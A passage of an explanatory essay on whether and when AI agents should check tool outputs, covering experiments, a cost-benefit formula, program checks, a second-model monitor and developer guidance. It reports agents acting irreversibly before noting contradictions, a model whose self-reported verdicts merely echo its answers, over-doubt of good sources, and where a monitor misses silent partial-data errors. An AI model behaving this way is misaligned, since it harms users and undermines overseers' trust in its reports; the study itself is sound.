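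Each model received proposed puzzle solutions that broke at least one condition. When asked whether a proposal was valid and allowed to write out their reasoning, eleven of the twelve models rejected 90–100% of these false solutions, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. In separate trials, the models were asked to solve the puzzle and received the same false solution as a user's suggestion or a tool's output. They adopted 93–100% of the solutions they had rejected when asked to check them, and Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every false solution, adopted them all.

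Probably the models could do the check but didn't do it unless asked. The result doesn't mean that they knowingly gave wrong answers. Checking and solving took place in separate trials, so a model solving the puzzle couldn't see that it had rejected the same proposal elsewhere.

The high rejection rates may also exaggerate how well the models could check. Every proposal in that test was false, so a model that always answered "invalid" would have scored 100%. In a fairer test, the models judged single conditions, some met and some broken. Guessing would have scored 50%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53%, but eleven models scored between 67% and 100%, so most had some ability to check.

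The gap was smaller but still large on physics and biology problems. In the 18 combinations of model and task where the checking results were informative, models adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected. In 13 of those combinations, they adopted more than 80%. Models were usually about as likely to use an answer they had rejected as one they had not. The exception was a task with an especially easy check, comparing two strands of DNA letter by letter. There, models were less likely to use an answer they had correctly rejected.

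Experiments on the models' internal activations suggest that a model can encode the result of a check without using it. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, a pattern in the activations distinguished wrong answers with the right last digit from those with the wrong one. Strengthening this pattern raised the share of suggested answers that Gemma accepted from 37% to 53%. It had almost no effect in Llama, although the pattern was at least as clear in that model.

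Asking a model afterwards whether a source was right may not help either. The researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B wrong answers to 60 arithmetic problems. When they asked for its verdict on each suggested answer before it gave its own, it labeled 58 correct. When they asked after it had answered, it labeled 29 correct, close to the 28 it had used. When they altered its activations so that it stopped using the suggested answers, it labeled all 60 incorrect. Its later verdicts seem to have followed from its own answers, so they weren't an independent check.

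Stronger models that reason at length may check more often without being told. But the fact that a model can recognise bad data doesn't mean it will do so while working on something else. A safer design runs the check as a separate step before the model answers, and the surrounding software holds back any figure that fails until a person or program has rechecked it. Ordinary code can multiply 60 by 7,000 or compare a transfer with a bank balance, whether or not the model initiates the check.

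## When a check is worth its cost

Ordinary code can run a check even if the model wouldn't have thought to, but someone still has to decide which figures to check. Every check takes resources to run, and most also flag some correct figures, which a person or program must then investigate. A check is worth running if the losses it prevents outweigh the resources spent running it and investigating false alarms.

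Suppose a report has probability p of being catastrophically wrong, the check's catch rate is s, and catching the error avoids a loss of L. The check then saves p × s × L per report on average. Let c be the cost of running the check, k the cost of looking into a flag, and f the false alarm rate. A report is wrong and flagged with probability p × s, and correct but flagged with probability (1 − p) × f, so the check pays when:

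p × s × L > c + k × (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a source makes one catastrophic error in every 1,000 reports. A check costs 2 cents per report, catches 60% of these errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct reports, and each flag costs $5 to investigate. Checking 100,000 reports costs $2,000. The check flags 60 of the 100 wrong reports and 1,998 of the 99,900 correct ones, and investigating these 2,058 flags costs another $10,290. The total is $12,290, or about $205 for each error caught, so the check is worth its cost if a catastrophic error would cost more than $205.

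About four-fifths of the money goes on false alarms. The threshold therefore depends much more on the false alarm rate than on the price of the check:

| What changes | The check pays once the loss exceeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $205 |
| The check is free | $172 |
| It catches 90% of errors instead of 60% | $138 |
| It raises no false alarms | $38 |
| Errors are ten times as common (1%) | $25 |
| Errors are a tenth as common (0.01%) | $2,005 |

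Recalculating a total rarely flags a correct figure. Asking a model whether a figure looks plausible flags correct figures more often, so that check is worth doing only when much more is at stake.

The calculation assumes that investigating a flag always reveals the error and that the agent then acts on the result. But some models use answers they have rejected elsewhere. If an agent went ahead with half of the errors the check exposed, the threshold would double to about $410.

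### When the error rate is uncertain

The hardest number to estimate is p. After 1,000 clean reports, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3%, which would put the threshold at about $71. But the true rate could be so low that no realistic loss would justify a check.

Uncertainty about the error rate p is a reason to check more. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The expected saving and the expected cost both change in proportion to p, so the right estimate is the ordinary average, 0.505%. Using this average instead of 0.1%, which is ten times the lower rate and a tenth of the higher, lowers the threshold from $205 to about $44.

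The chance of error also depends on the particular figure. The investor who expected a dividend of 51.5 pence, with odds of 100,000 to 1, and then read that it was 5,150 pence was 91% confident that the report was wrong. She can see that something is odd without a 2-cent check. If looking up the dividend elsewhere costs $5, she should do it whenever a mistake would cost more than about $5.50.

All of these thresholds treat a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million as equal to a certain loss of $1,000. A large bank can reason this way, but a person with $1 million in savings should start checking well below the calculated threshold. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though they expect to pay more than they get back.

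### What a flag and a pass mean

The same 100,000 reports show how much the result of the check should change a reader's mind:

| Result | Correct reports | Wrong reports | Chance that a report is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,998 | 60 | 2.9% |
| Passed | 97,902 | 40 | 0.04% |

A flagged report is about 29 times more likely to be wrong than it was before the flag, but it is still 97% likely to be right. An agent that rejected every flagged report would discard 33 correct reports for each wrong one.

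A flag justifies consulting a second source. Suppose the second source is also right 99.9% of the time, gets its data independently, and would make this particular mistake in one of every ten errors. If the two figures match, the chance that both are wrong is about three in a million. If they differ, the flagged figure is about 30 times more likely than the other to be wrong. Without the flag, the agent would have no reason to prefer either of two equally reliable sources that disagreed.

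A pass is weaker evidence. It reduces the chance of error from 0.1% to 0.04%, because the check misses 40 of the 100 errors.

### How far to go before acting

These figures suggest a sequence. An agent should simply act when little is at stake, run a cheap check when more is, consult an independent source if the check raises a flag, and ask a person or hold off if doubt remains. Very high stakes can justify the later steps even for a report that has passed the check. If consulting a second source costs $5, asking a person costs $50, and either would reveal any error, the thresholds are:

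| Next step | Worth taking on a flagged report if the loss exceeds | Worth taking on a passed report if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Consult a second source | $172 | $12,200 |
| Ask a person | $1,700 | $122,000 |

A model should normally check a second source before asking a person, because that takes less time and effort. Asking a person is most useful when the sources disagree, when no independent source exists, or when the person knows something that isn't written down.

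L is the loss that catching the error would avoid, so it depends on whether someone could undo the action later and would notice the need to. If a company can reverse a mistaken $10,000 payment for $50, it loses only $50 when it notices the mistake, but nobody has a reason to look for a silent error. If one such mistake in ten went unnoticed, the average loss would be 0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $10,000, or $1,045. That is enough to justify the check, while a loss of $50 is not.

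An agent can often make an action easier to undo. It can save a draft, copy a file before changing it, or send a small payment before a large one. Sometimes it only has to do things in the right order. In one of the AGENTABSTAIN tasks, Liu and colleagues told agents to cancel a flight and book another, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing this out, though reading the whole request first would have taken almost no extra work.

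Models don't seem to become much more careful when an action has consequences. In tasks with a hidden problem, agents refused or asked a question in 63% of cases where the user wanted them to change something, such as deleting a file, and in 62% of cases where the user only wanted information. Refusing or asking was always the right response, so a perfect agent would show no difference either. But these agents missed more than a third of the problems, and it would have been better if they had missed fewer of those that led to real changes.

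Models struggled most with conflicting evidence. On average, they handled both versions of a task correctly in 28% of the pairs where one version contained conflicting evidence, compared with 67% of the pairs where one version lacked a necessary tool. An agent can see that a tool is missing from its list, but it has to compare two records to notice that they conflict.

Liu and colleagues also describe a similar sequence proposed by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian. A checkpoint blocks a tool call if the request is unclear, if the agent hasn't verified something it needs to know, or if the agent lacks the authority to act. The agent must then ask for clarification, run a limited check or hand the task to a person.

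### Fixed checks before a record changes

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested fixed program checks that run just before an agent acts. Their agents handled customer service for a simulated airline, whose booking software carried out any correctly formatted request, even if the airline's rules forbade it. In 78% of the failures, the booking records ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

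The researchers wrote four short programs that inspect a proposed change and the current records before the change goes through. One program blocks a cancellation unless the fare, the timing, the insurance and the flights already taken make the booking eligible. If a program blocks a request, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can try something else. The programs make no model calls, so they cost almost nothing to run.

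With these checks, the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 attempts, and a larger repeat of the test found almost the same improvement. The share of tasks the model completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test, and the true gain could be close to zero.

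The checks differed widely in accuracy. The cancellation check blocked 161 requests and was right every time. A check on baggage charges blocked 42 requests, of which only two broke the rules, so a flag from it meant a 5% chance of a violation, not far above the 2.9% in the earlier example. That might have justified a second look, but the program stopped the request outright. Anyone installing such checks should count how often they are right, because inaccurate checks look just as authoritative as accurate ones.

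An agent can still fail a task after a check correctly blocks an action. In one case, the agent kept hitting the same block, never found a permitted alternative, and failed all five attempts. The checks also didn't help in a simulated shop whose software already enforced the rules. The success rate there fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, but the difference could be due to chance, and a bug in one of the checks explains much of it.

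These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. Reddy and colleagues didn't test the checks on new tasks or try simply reminding the agent of the relevant rules. The reasons the programs returned may have helped as much as the blocks did.

The programs also rely on the airline's records. In one task, a user lied to get a cancellation, and the cancellation check blocked it because the check used the booking record instead of what the user said. Agents with the checks succeeded in all 16 attempts at this task, while those without them succeeded at most once in 16. But if the booking record had been wrong, the same check could have approved a forbidden cancellation or blocked a permitted one.

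### A second model as monitor

A monitor can also check an agent's answer against what the tools returned. Kaynar and colleagues built their monitor from a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ordinary code. Once an error has appeared, the second model reviews each of the agent's steps and may send the agent advice. When the agent is ready to answer, the code looks for the answer's main figures in the tool outputs and recalculates totals, averages and counts. If something doesn't match, the agent gets one chance to revise.

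Across four agents and nine kinds of tool failure, the monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced confident false answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. It made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps. For Claude Haiku 4.5, false answers fell by 6.9 percentage points, but correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. That is a net benefit if a false answer does at least as much harm as a correct one does good.

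The code was essential. In an early version, the researchers asked the second model whether the answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. The second model had no way to determine the right answer, so its judgments were largely guesses.

The monitor did worst when a tool returned only part of the data, the failure that most resembles a silent error. Confident false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of these 324 runs, the monitor never intervened because no error message had appeared. Waiting for an error message saves money on runs without one, but it misses the cases that most need attention.

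Recalculating doesn't help in these cases either, because the code adds up the same incomplete rows. A better check would use a different program to count the rows and compare the number received with the number in the file. This takes one extra tool call and would have shown that half the revenue records were missing.

OpenAI makes always-on agents, called dots, that carry out continuing tasks for their users. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists "a separate check before dots act" among the safeguards.

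### People who supervise automation

The last step in the sequence is to ask a person, but people are poor at watching for rare failures. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel, and catch any problems on the engine gauges that an automatic system missed. The volunteers caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. When they had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they caught nearly all of the failures.

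Even the better version of that system missed one problem in eight, so it was far less reliable than a good database. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) studied more dependable systems and found that people monitored them less well as reliability increased. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research and concluded that both experts and beginners become complacent, mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate the problem.

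Watching a reliable system less closely can be reasonable. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers can't call people complacent without first working out how often those people should check. By the rule above, a lower chance of error justifies fewer checks if the possible loss stays the same. The danger is that people may also check less often when the possible loss is enormous.

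Language models don't get bored, so these findings may not apply to them directly. A model could still learn a similar habit, though. If the tools it uses in training hardly ever fail, checking them almost never improves its results and sometimes wastes effort, so training would tend to discourage checking. This could plausibly explain how agents behaved in recent experiments, but nobody has shown that it does.

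The research on people supports fixed checks before high-stakes actions. A program that compares every large payment with the account balance works as well after a million successes as on the first day. But a rule to "check if something looks wrong" depends on attention, which people lose when a system seldom fails.

Random checks can reveal errors that pass every cheap check, and they help to estimate p, which is an input to the rule. They are a poor way to prevent losses, however. Comparing a random 1% of 100,000 reports with an independent source, at $5 a report, would cost $5,000 and find on average only one of the 100 catastrophic errors.

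Supervisors can also test themselves with planted errors. Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert the image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, which gives screeners something to find and shows managers how often they miss it. A company could do the same with its agents by occasionally planting a wrong dividend and seeing whether anyone notices, provided that software removes the error before anyone trades on it. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, because people who catch absurd figures may still miss a subtly outdated rule.

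### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave. It says that Claude might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool "unless there's clear evidence it is faulty", and should be suitably sceptical of unreliable websites.

This is sensible advice about what to believe. It is reasonable to trust a good calculator, and Lackey thought both sides of the argument about authority could accept a similar rule, which was to follow an authority unless there is strong evidence against it. But the advice leaves open whether Claude should look for such evidence. After a silent error, there may be none until someone counts the rows or estimates the total. A model could follow the advice either by waiting for evidence or by running a quick test before sending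 money.

Elsewhere in the document, Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they think clear rules make most sense when errors are very damaging or when there is reason to doubt an individual's judgement. Both conditions often apply to an agent about to make a large payment based on a single figure. That is a good argument for a fixed check at that point, though it doesn't appear in the document. They also write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", which counts against checking everything.

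OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Under the original version, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models should assume that tool outputs contain "untrusted data". The passage is about authority. If a web page contains an instruction, the model should treat it as information about the page and not as a command. This rule doesn't require the model to doubt the numbers it reads.

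The parts of the Model Spec more relevant to checking concern consequences. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) uses wrong medication doses as an example of a mistake in carrying out a task, and recommends reducing the harm by, among other things, controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty. It also tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that fill in missing details while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

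OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version asks models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and to be truthful about what they are uncertain of. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes two changes that affect checking. Users can now override the instruction to control and communicate side effects, so a user could presumably tell an agent to stop asking for confirmation. The new version also tells models to treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a test. In terms of the rule, a model shouldn't lower L because it suspects that nothing is at stake. This could matter because some models, like Gemini 3, readily conclude that real events are fictional.

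Anthropic's sentence about tools mainly concerns p, the chance that a source is wrong, while these parts of the Model Spec mainly concern L, the harm if it is. An agent has to combine the two. A trustworthy tool's output may need no check before a chat answer but a quick one before a bank transfer, even though the tool is equally reliable in both cases.

Written guidance also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic says much the same about Claude and its constitution.

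### The case against routine checking

False alarms add up over a long task. Suppose an agent uses 50 figures from the source in the earlier example and checks each one. It has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm, but only a 3% chance of catching a catastrophic error. If every flag went to a person, most jobs would stop for no good reason, and the person might soon start approving flags without reading them.

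If waiting for the check also costs 10 cents per report in lost time, the threshold rises from $205 to about $370. For a trading program, or a doctor who needs a dose immediately, the loss from waiting could easily be greater than the expected loss from an error.

Checking can also make a model doubt good sources, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when researchers told it to verify every request. If a source is right 99.9% of the time, a small increase in needless doubt can do more damage than the rare errors.

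A new check may lead people to drop a better one. Suppose an accountant reads every large invoice and notices 80% of the catastrophic errors. If she stops because a program now checks the invoices and catches 60%, the company will miss 40 of every 100 catastrophic errors instead of 20.

These objections apply most strongly to asking a model or a person to be suspicious of everything. They apply much less to a few lines of code that compare a payment with the bank balance, which run in a fraction of a second and almost never stop a valid payment.
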